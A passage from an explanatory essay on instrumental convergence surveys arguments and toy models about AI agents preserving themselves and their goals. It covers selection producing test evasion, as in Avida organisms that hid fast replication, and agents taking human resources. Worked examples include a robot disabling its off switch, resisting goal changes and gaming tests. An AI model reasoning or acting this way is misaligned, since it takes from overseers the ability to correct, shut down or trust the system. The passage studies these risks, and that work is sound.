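However, an agent can treat survival as an instrumental goal without having a survival instinct. If intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, then a sufficiently intelligent chess robot will work out that it has to be on to play. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), a sceptical writer asked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct. Hinton argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

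Hinton had earlier summed up a chatbot experiment with the words "They want to survive like we do." The subgoal argument doesn't support "like we do", because it gives an agent a reason to survive only as a means to another goal.

Zador and LeCun's argument works better against the idea that intelligence alone makes a machine want power. They still disagree with Omohundro about how easily people can choose a goal that can't be pursued by dangerous means. Zador and LeCun assume the robots will remain under human command, while Omohundro thinks even a goal as harmless as playing chess needs very careful design.

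### How many goals favour staying on?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) approach the question by counting. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Each process consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. A policy gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms.

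Suppose the cleaning robot must end up in one of four states and stay there forever: parked in the kitchen, parked in the hall, parked in the bedroom, or off. If it maximises its average reward over an endless future, only the final state's reward matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, an optimal robot avoids being switched off. With a thousand possible final states, being off would be best in one case in a thousand.

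The theorem doesn't rely on random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in six of them. So even if the designer's assignment makes the off state best, another state is best in 18 of the 24 assignments.

The general version compares sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome can be a single state or a repeating pattern of states. Suppose that relabelling the states can turn one set into part of another, and that neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown usually corresponds to a single state that the agent can't leave, so fewer rearrangements tend to favour it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost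 leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in a state, as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

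Here *V*\* is the largest discounted reward available from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there now, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2. A robot that can go straight to any of the four final states has a power of 4/5, the expected value of the best of four draws. More power isn't always better for the agent's actual goal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal in only a third of cases.

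### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks are rarely like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They describe an environment in which two of the most valuable actions are hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. In theory, the agent has more power in that environment, but a real agent would never find them and would have more usable options elsewhere.

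Designers also don't assign rewards at random. The owner's assignment is one of the 24, and the other 23 are relevant only if we know nothing about how the owner chose. If the owner deliberately rewards the robot for switching off when asked, the count is of very little use for predicting what the robot will do. But training may leave the robot pursuing something other than what its owner meant to reward, as in the earlier example of the dust sensor.

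In an online discussion of the theorems, Elstner agrees that they describe what happens when someone selects from a range of agents, rather than what a single trained agent will probably do. Elstner adds that later work by Victoria Krakovna does point towards conclusions about individual agents.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this literature more broadly. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. The argument that AI agents will seek power and disempower humanity in the process needs a strong version of the convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes a version that is strong enough. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a reason why catastrophe might not follow even if a weaker version is true. A state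 that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy every rival, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

Turner and colleagues would accept part of this, since they say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The weaker version still matters for shutdown, because a robot can stop its owner from switching it off by locking a door, without disempowering humanity.

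### What if an agent's desires were random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers Bostrom's view that goals and intelligence can vary independently, and asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. He gives each possible world a random number for how much the agent wants it. These numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.

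Given any two actions, this agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. If the cleaning robot could only choose between being off and staying in the kitchen, it would be equally likely to choose either. This is consistent with Turner's theorem, since the robot with four final states favours staying on only because doing so leads to three of them.

Gallow does find that random desires favour actions that lead to more choices later, but such actions aren't always safe. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. If there are at most ten rounds, it has eleven plans: to take the safe option in one of the ten rounds, or never to take it. Ten of these plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if all the plans are equally likely, the agent will probably start by risking its life.

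He also finds a bias towards actions with more predictable results. The expected utility of an action that could lead to ten equally likely worlds is the average of ten random numbers, so it is seldom very high or very low. The expected utility of an action with one certain result is a single random number, so it is more likely to be the highest. But this needn't favour survival either, since a future that contains a new and disruptive agent may be harder to predict than one without it.

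Gallow's other main objection is that an agent may not pursue useful resources if getting them has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources easily. Gallow answers that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, and an agent that wants to calculate pi may not want to stop calculating to seize resources.

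Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support Bostrom's conclusions about danger. For example, if promoting a goal means making it more likely, one has to specify a baseline for comparison. An expected-utility maximiser can avoid that particular problem by comparing its available actions with each other.

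Random sampling is the weakest part of Gallow's case for predicting what real agents will do, because it sets aside the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. People mostly build agents for jobs that take time, and being shut down would usually stop an agent from finishing its job. But if training can give an agent the goal its designers want, it might also be able to make the agent accept shutdown. Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

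### Would an agent protect its goals?

Gallow finds more support for goal preservation than for anything else on Bostrom's list. In his example, an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it is certain to choose the first prize. The agent may also care about the change itself, so it has to compare three possible worlds. If the values it assigns to these worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best world is one in which it keeps its desires.

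An agent's design can matter more than these odds. In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by how they evaluate their own future. Suppose the cleaning robot could replace its goal with one that any floor satisfies, even a dirty one. It has a 95 per cent chance of getting the floor clean if it keeps its current goal, but only a 5 per cent chance if it changes it, because it will then sit still.

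A robot that foresees this and judges the result by its present utility function compares 0.95 with 0.05 and keeps its goal. The same comparison gives it a reason to resist if its owner tries to change the goal. A robot that judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment compares 0.95 with a guaranteed 1 and changes its goal. A robot that ignores how the change would affect its later behaviour sees no difference and might change its goal by accident.

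Even a robot that judges the future by its present goal will sometimes accept a new one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a system might do so if the likely alternative, such as shutdown, is worse. For instance, if the owner threatens to scrap a floor-cleaning robot unless it agrees to value clean windows as much as clean floors, the robot should agree, because spending half its time on floors is better than spending none. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another exception, in which an agent could adopt a real desire for costly revenge and show it to its rivals to deter them. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it.

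Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so failing to pursue it isn't irrational. Answering comments on the paper, Southan allows that an agent might have a moral reason not to adopt a goal that would make it act wrongly later. But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume that there are moral facts, so its defenders can't use that reason.

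A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that people will probably build AI systems that judge later states by the values they start with, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. The cleaning robot, for example, refuses the easier goal because the change is bad by the goal it has when it decides. So even if Southan and colleagues are right about what rationality requires, a robot with this design would still protect its goal. But their argument does undermine the claim that every rational agent must do so.

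### Which agents have most reason to protect themselves

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect general-purpose agents to try to preserve themselves because survival helps with almost any goal. They also think an agent could learn to do this by imitating people. An agent that had taken control of its own reward would also have a reason to stop anyone from taking that control away. They propose building a non-agentic AI instead, which a later section describes.

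Agents that plan far ahead have more reason to preserve themselves. Suppose the robot values each full hour of cleaning, and there is a 1 per cent chance every hour that its owner will switch it off permanently. It could disable the switch, but this would take ten minutes of cleaning time.

| Hours of work planned | Expected hours lost to the switch | Worth disabling it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | No |
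| 5 | 0.15 | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 100 | 37 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 901 | Yes |

The short job is safe only because disabling the switch takes time. If it took no time, the robot would gain by disabling the switch even for one hour's work.

The argument is stronger for open-ended goals because there is always more work that shutdown would prevent. Bounded goals don't remove the problem entirely, as Bostrom shows with an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it has nothing better to do and checking has no downside, it will keep checking, and it could always use more resources for further tests. A cleaning robot could inspect a spotless floor forever for the same reason. For the robot to stop, its goal would need a deadline, a penalty for extra effort, or a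 standard of "clean enough".

Whether an agent acts to preserve itself depends as much on the actions available to it as on its goal. A robot that can only steer and vacuum may have no way to affect the switch, however many hours of work it would lose. If it can also lock doors, order spare parts or copy its program to another machine, it has more ways to stay on, and it is more likely that at least one of them would take less working time than it would save. But if the goal is only that someone does the work, and another robot would do the rest just as well, none of these actions is worth even a little lost working time.

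## Could competition among copies produce survival goals that nobody chose?

An agent may also protect itself because it descends from agents that did, as in the earlier example of the owner who scraps robots that stall and copies the rest.

### How quickly a small advantage spreads

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection. The members of a population must vary, their copies or successors must resemble them, and some variants must last longer or spread faster than others. The variation must also cause the difference in success. Suppose robots that dock at 25 per cent charge last longer than those that dock at 20, but only because they happen to work in houses without stairs. Their group will grow for a while, but there is no selection for the higher threshold.

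Now suppose the higher number does help. One robot in a million has it at first, and its line grows 1 per cent faster per generation than the rest. If *p*₀ is the starting share, *pₙ* the share after *n* generations and *s* the advantage in growth, then

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = (1+s)^n\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The new robots make up half the population when the left side equals 1, which takes ln(999,999)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations. With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes about 145.

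| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach 1% | To reach half | To reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 930 | 1,390 | 1,850 |
| 10% | 97 | 145 | 193 |

With the smaller advantage, fewer than one robot in a hundred has the new number during the first 930 generations, so an inspector who looked at a few dozen robots would probably miss it. The 1,390 generations take nearly four years at one generation a day, or 58 days at one an hour.

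Most new variants never get this far. If a line starts with a single robot, and the number of copies each robot leaves varies randomly around its average, a 1 per cent advantage gives the line only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping early extinction. A 10 per cent advantage raises the chance to about 18 per cent. Unreliable copying can also stop the spread. If one copy in a hundred reverts to the old number, that cancels a 1 per cent advantage.

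### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs could evolve. He started it with one program of 80 instructions that could do nothing but copy itself. The programs shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and took turns on the processor. Copying was slightly unreliable, which supplied variation, and the system killed off the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray set no target for the programs because he thought one would limit what could evolve.

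To jump to another piece of code, a Tierra program gives a short pattern of instructions, and the system looks for the nearest complementary pattern, which may be in a neighbouring program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that some programs had no copying code of their own and ran a neighbour's instead. They were shorter, so they took less work to copy, and they spread. Programs without a matching pattern escaped these parasites. Later, hyper-parasites took over the parasites' processor time, and cheaters exploited programs that had come to share code with one another. Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but it produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing.

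A Tierra parasite has no goal and doesn't know it has neighbours, so a program can live at others' expense even if neither the program nor anyone else intended it. But Ray wrote the ability to copy into the first program, and he designed the instructions so that a mutated program would often still run. In the machine code of a real computer, almost any mutation breaks the program. Ray thought this might prevent significant evolution outside a virtual machine, though he also said his most urgent reason for using one was the danger of evolving viruses. An agent that runs on a language model has less of this protection, because its written instructions usually still make sense after a few words change.

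### Organisms that played dead

The other case comes from Avida, a similar system in which digital organisms copy themselves and can run faster by performing certain tasks. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates. To do this, he needed to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

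Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the main environment. Replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. He tested organisms only when a new mutation appeared, so a line that passed once kept the benefit for all its unmutated descendants. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent as the experiment ran and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster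 than its ancestors.

These organisms had no intentions, although replicating except when tested looks deceptive. They came to conceal their faster replication because the main environment rewarded it and the test removed only the organisms that displayed it during testing. Concealment can therefore evolve without any prior wish to conceal. Not every test has this effect, since Ofria's last one worked.

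### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development is likely to meet Lewontin's conditions. AI agents vary because customers adapt them to different tasks. New systems resemble older ones, even without exact copying, because they reuse their designs and training data or imitate their behaviour. Some systems spread further because more people adopt them.

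Hendrycks expects selfish systems to spread furthest. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose a company has one AI that it can easily switch off and another that it has built into its daily operations. It is more likely to discard the first, so over time the remaining AIs are those that are hard to remove. Hendrycks also expects an AI told not to get caught breaking the law to outperform one told never to break it, because it has more options. And since people can reward only what looks useful to them, systems that tell users what they want to hear will do well.

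Competition between companies makes these traits harder to correct. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that doesn't, so companies give their AIs vaguer tasks and more power, such as access to bank accounts or authority to hire and fire. Hendrycks already sees companies giving up oversight to stay competitive in the move from the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that their own developers don't fully understand.

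Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Animals help others that can return the favour, and people would have little to offer AIs far more capable than themselves. Animals also help relatives. The usual condition for this to evolve is

$$rB > C$$

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to the relative and *r* how closely they are related. Between an AI and a person *r* is practically zero, so no realistic benefit would be large enough. Competition between groups wouldn't help either once groups made up only of AIs outperformed groups that included people. But the arguments about favours and groups apply only when AIs no longer need people. While people supply the hardware, electricity and customers, an AI that nobody wants to keep will not spread very far.

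Selfishness, as Hendrycks defines it, differs from self-preservation. He points out that an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its copies, or even by sacrificing itself for them. He also thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals that didn't waste resources on paperclips. His definition is broad enough to cover an AI that does a job well enough to put people out of work, even if anyone can still switch it off. The example of the AI that is hard to remove is much closer to a survival goal.

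The argument about breaking the law also holds only if the AI that breaks it can tell when it will get away with an offence, or if penalties are low. If one offence in a hundred is detected, and the penalty is 200 times what an offence earns, the law-abiding AI does better.

There is now some experimental evidence that competition can produce traits nobody selected for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a market of agents that run on language models. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it, with instructions mutated from those of one of the five most profitable agents. In a control condition, the parent is a random member of the population. The agents evolved undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The paper attributes this to correlated traits, which change together because they have a common cause. The experimenters designed the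 market to demonstrate this effect, so the result is better evidence that it can happen than that it often will. A survival goal could spread in the same way if, for example, the habits that made an agent profitable also made it guard its own funds.

### Breeding and blind selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that we can infer little from this about which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet people have bred many dogs to be obedient and gentle, the opposite of selfish, often by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks establishes that selection in this wide sense will occur, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what spreads.

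They distinguish domesticated animals from feral ones by who controls reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people decide whether it breeds, and feral if it escapes and chooses its own mates. By this test, AI systems are domesticated. Developers decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other language models and making slightly different copies of itself. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival products, while natural selection mostly works on small, undirected changes that parents pass to their offspring.

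Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. But under domestication, a dangerous trait spreads only if someone wants it or fails to notice it.

Hendrycks anticipates this objection and replies that competition mostly determines developers' choices, so it makes little difference whether we call the process artificial or natural selection. If removing selfish traits makes one developer's AI less competitive, another developer may leave them in. Boudry and Friederich respond that the outcome depends on what competition rewards. Aviation is highly competitive, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar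 argument about nuclear power, though they concede that AI has a much wider range of uses and that its workings are harder to understand.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which favours submissiveness over dominance. The main risk it identifies is that an AI that tries to please its users will confirm their unrealistic beliefs. The selection argument counts against Hendrycks's prediction of domineering AIs, but the risk of flattery supports his point about systems that only appear useful. Few developers set out to make an AI that flatters people, so flattery is an example of a trait that nobody chose.

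Breeders can stop a bad variant from spreading even if they miss some copies. Suppose robots that argue against replacement spread 5 per cent faster per generation because some owners give in. If inspections remove a share *d* of these robots each generation, the variant's numbers change by a factor of 1.05(1 – *d*). The variant declines if *d* is above about 4.8 per cent, so even fairly poor inspections could be enough.

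That calculation assumes that *d* stays the same, but in Avida it fell because organisms evolved that could pass the test. Breeders can also measure the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that repaired faulty software by evolving changes to it. When researchers asked it to fix a sorting program and checked only whether the output was in order, it produced a useless version that always returned an empty list, even though the researchers had made every decision about what to reward.

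Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI could understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that, for natural selection to be responsible, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without the designers managing to stop this. Avida weakens the first reply, because its organisms evolved to hide fast replication without any prior motive. But those organisms copied themselves, and Ofria only removed some of the copies. An AI company decides which models to copy, so a similar process would need some other steady reward for the hidden trait, such as more sales.

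### What would make AI development more like blind selection

The conditions of AI development don't all point the same way.

| | Closer to breeding | Closer to blind selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Developers decide what to train and release | AIs copy themselves, or an automatic rule copies whichever earn most |
| **Changes** | Engineers make and test them | Errors and unreviewed changes accumulate |
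| **Success** | Depends on tests, customers and regulators | Depends on staying hidden or being hard to remove |
| **Withdrawal** | The developer can withdraw a faulty system | Users depend on it, or nobody can find every copy |

Today's commercial models belong mostly in the first column because developers control their training and release. But developers don't fully understand the systems they choose, and a company that can't operate without an AI has partly lost the ability to withdraw it. Boudry and Friederich compare this lack of understanding to breeding before genetics, when farmers selected crops without knowing how inheritance worked and sometimes got poisonous potatoes. Those farmers could still refuse to replant a crop with unwanted traits.

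Copies of an agent could evolve only if they differed in ways that they passed on and their success affected which agents ran next. Running a large number of them isn't enough. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem in September 2026. Such a group would evolve only if it also met both conditions. A company would meet them if it automatically copied the instructions of its most successful agents every night without anyone reading the changes, even if it still owned all the computers.

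The largest step would be for AIs to copy themselves without permission and pass on their variations. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such feral AIs would be dangerous, and that these AIs might resist being switched off. Limits on copying, which a later section covers, are meant to prevent this. Some writers also expect the goals of such agents to change. A later section considers van Hateren's claim that assigned goals drift towards reproduction.

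The effect of selection is harder to predict when AIs design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that the traits of such AIs will depend partly on how well earlier systems design and spread their descendants, in a process very unlike biological evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that a highly intelligent AI would plan its successors instead of leaving them to chance. But planning doesn't remove selection if many AIs make different plans, because those that put more of their resources into successors could still become more common, whatever each of them intended.

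Even without human control, selection might not produce purely selfish AIs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* argues that behaviour that benefits people can serve as a hedge against systematic risk, which affects many at once. Suppose the number of self-directed copies grows by 20 per cent in nine years out of ten and falls by 90 per cent in the tenth, while the number of helpful copies stays constant. A line that produces only self-directed copies shrinks by about 6 per cent a year in the long run. One that produces half of each every year grows by about 2.6 per cent a year, so the mixture outgrows either type alone. The paper also finds a minimum "targeting accuracy" below which selection favours no helpful behaviour.

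### Would only evolved agents remain active?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that evolution is the only lasting source of intelligent behaviour. His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle. If *S* is the state of the puzzle and *n* the number of steps so far, its utility function is

$$u(S) = \begin{cases} 100-n & \text{if the blocks are in order}\\ -n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

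The program can solve the puzzle in two moves for a utility of 98. If it can also rewrite its utility function so that every state has infinite utility, Menezes expects it to do that and leave the blocks where they are, because moving them could not yield a higher utility. He argues that any designed superintelligence would eventually do the same, because it could get around any protection that people devised. He thinks evolved systems would remain active because evolution removes those that stop persisting.

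This argument fails for an agent that judges changes by its present goal. Rewriting the function in one step leaves the blocks out of order and has a utility of –1 under the original function, so the program should solve the puzzle instead. Menezes compares the 98 that the old function assigns to solving the puzzle with the infinity that the new function assigns to rewriting. As the previous section explained, only an agent that evaluates its future by the utility function it will have then would make that comparison. He may be right that people could not prevent a superintelligence from rewriting its goal, but the superintelligence would also need a reason to do so.

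Even an agent that did rewrite its goal might not become inactive. If its program can store only finite numbers and it adds up utility over time, it would gain utility from every extra moment of operation. It would then have reason to protect itself, like Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box. Menezes's conclusion holds only if the goal is completely satisfied whatever happens next.

He also claims that stronger protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it has more time to start an evolutionary process before it finds a way to change its goal. He doesn't estimate how likely it is to start one. An agent that protects its goal would have reason to avoid such a process, since copies that vary freely may come to pursue something else.

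Selection could still make Menezes partly right about which agents remain active. If some designed agents rewrite their goals and stop working, their owners will scrap them and copy those that keep going. After several rounds, most remaining agents would protect their goals, even if no designer had planned this. The agents might resist an owner who wanted to change their goals, even if those goals were as ordinary as cleaning floors.

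## How could such agents crowd out human activity?

A robot that occupies the only charging socket in a house all day stops its owner from charging a phone, even without intending any harm. Agents that survive or multiply could displace people in the same way on a larger scale. They could take land, energy or computers that people use, do people's work for less than people can live on, or run institutions so well that people are no longer needed in them.

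### Taking resources directly

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) ask when an agent would leave people alone. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the resources it sends there determine which actions are possible. An action can use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can then move to another region. The agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region:

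$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *Uᵢ* is the same whatever happens there.

Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from region *h*, where people live. Suppose that a better plan for the other regions exists, that region *h* can supply the extra resources it needs, and that extracting them doesn't permanently use up anything the agent already has. The theorem says that every optimal strategy of an indifferent agent then takes resources from region *h*. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, so long as

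$$U_{\text{plan}} > u + \Delta u_h$$

where Δ*uₕ* is the difference between the best and worst states of the region, as the agent values them.

A hypothetical agent in a desert calculates digits of pi. It can calculate 100 trillion digits with what it has, or 130 trillion if it also covers a nearby valley with solar panels. It will cover the valley if it is indifferent to what happens there, or if the difference between the valley at its best and at its worst is worth 20 trillion digits to it, since it gains 30 trillion. If the difference is worth 40 trillion, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the valley alone.

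The theorem guarantees only that the agent will do something in the valley that yields resources, and buying the residents' spare electricity would count. The result is harsher in the Bit Universe, a toy example from the same paper. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions count for more. If 1s in the region where people live count for nothing, and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If 1s there do count, it burns some bits and turns others into 1s, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, residents who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s lose it, so the agent would have to care about what they want, not just about the region.

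An agent would have no reason to extract resources from the region if doing so used more than it yielded, or if extra resources couldn't improve anything elsewhere. An agent that has already achieved a bounded goal meets the second condition, though it would also lose nothing by taking the resources. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that powerful agents would ignore humanity because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent could take both those resources and ours. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules (about 3 kilowatt-hours) of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living matter hold on average ten times that much energy.

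However, the model makes taking resources unusually easy. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, can act in every region at once, and loses nothing by waiting because only the final state counts. A real agent with a limited number of machines might have better uses for them than dismantling a town, at least until those uses ran out. The residents could also fight back, but the model treats them only as part of an environment that the agent can predict.

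Some writers expect powerful agents to cooperate with people because trade is useful for almost any goal. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades as long as trade gets it more than force would. They think this would protect people only while the agent was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Designers could prohibit particular ways of taking resources from people, but it is hard to list them all. On his site Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro imagines his chess robot robbing people at cash machines to pay for chess books. If its designers make it averse to going within ten feet of a cash machine, it robs people from just outside that distance. If they make it averse to taking things by force, it hires someone else to do it.

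Even a program without a goal can take resources that people need. The Morris worm, which used computers only to run and spread, moved across the early internet in November 1988 and often copied itself onto computers that already had it. The copies used so much processor time that many people couldn't do their own work. If a computer divides its time equally among its programs, a user's program running alongside nineteen copies of a worm gets a twentieth of it.

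### Doing the same work for less

Most agents would find it easier to buy electricity than to steal it. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek distinguishes machines that get resources outside the market, such as computer viruses, from machines that get them in the market by being more productive or more patient than people.

If a clerk earns $20 an hour and an agent can do an hour of the clerk's work for $2 of energy and hardware, employers might at first pay $15 for an hour of the agent's work. Anyone with a spare computer could then run another copy and keep $13. People would keep adding copies until the price fell close to $2, and the clerk could then earn only about $2 for the same hour's work. A shortage of copies would last only until someone found more computers, because copies don't need the training time that can make a shortage of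 human clerks last for years.

Physical work could also become cheap. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. At 40 hours a week, it would take about 25 weeks. Over five years of continuous work, the purchase price comes to about 70 cents an hour, not counting electricity and repairs.

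Lower pay would matter less if the cost of living fell as much. Suppose the clerk needs $40 a day, of which $25 pays for other people's labour and $15 for land and energy. If agents do all the labour for a tenth of the price, the $25 falls to $2.50. But millions of copies also need electricity and land for their computers. The last row of the table assumes that land and energy triple in price, and that they originally made up 50 cents of the agent's $2.

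| | Pay per hour | Labour in a day's living costs | Land and energy | Hours of work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | $20 | $25 | $15 | 2 |
| With agents, land and energy at the old price | $2 | $2.50 | $15 | 8.75 |
| With agents, land and energy three times as expensive | $3 | $3.75 | $45 | 16.25 |

Pay rises to $3 in the last row because the agents have become more expensive to run. But living costs rise much faster, because people need proportionally more land and energy than the agents do.

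Hanson (2001) modelled economic growth with machine intelligence and argues that machines don't always lower wages. While computers are expensive, they do only the tasks at which they are much better than people, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. As computers become cheaper, they take over tasks at which they are only slightly better, and wages fall. The number of machine intelligences then grows quickly to meet demand while each one consumes less, so machine workers face much the same decline as human workers.

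### Korinek's economy of humans and machines

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) describes both people and machines as entities that absorb resources (food for people, electricity for machines), supply work, and grow in number or quality depending on what they absorb. Economists usually describe people as agents who consume, and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek compares people's possible future with what happened to horses, which worked alongside farmers for centuries until tractors made them useless in agriculture.

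Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple version of the model:

$$Y = T^{\alpha}(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}$$

*Y* is output, *T* is the fixed supply of a resource such as land, and α is the share of output that goes to the resource's owners. *Lₕ* and *Lₘ* are the numbers of humans and machines, and *Aₕ* and *Aₘ* are their productivities. As in Malthus's theory of population, each group grows until its members have just enough to maintain themselves.

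For example, let α be one half, and let a machine do as much work as a person for a quarter of the upkeep. Suppose the land would support one million people if there were no machines.

| Who owns the land | People (millions) | Machines (millions) | Pay for labour, as a share of what a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| People, who also own the machines | 1.33 | 2.67 | 25% |
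| Machines | 0 | 16 | 12.5% |

If people own everything, the machines let more people live on the same land. Pay falls by half, but rent from the land makes up the difference. If the machines own the land, a person with only labour to sell would earn an eighth of what they need. The economy would still have customers, because the machines would buy what they need to maintain themselves and multiply. Real birth rates tend to fall as people get richer, so the population figures are best read as the number of people the land could support.

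Korinek's general result, which he calls an "Iron Law", is that if machines keep becoming more productive, the value of human labour and the number of people both fall towards zero. This happens unless people keep ownership of everything, machines have no use for the scarce resources that people live on, or human labour remains essential to something that machines need. Demand from other people isn't enough to meet the last condition. People who prefer a human hairdresser can pay one another for haircuts, but that won't buy them any farmland if its owners don't need haircuts.

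There is little sign of such an economy yet. Korinek counts investment as resources absorbed by machines. In the US in 2018, investment was 18 per cent of output, while household consumption was 68 per cent. He thinks the true share absorbed by machines is higher because much spending on them is recorded as a business expense rather than as investment. But people make most of these investments for their own later benefit, so even a much higher share wouldn't mean machines were competing with them.

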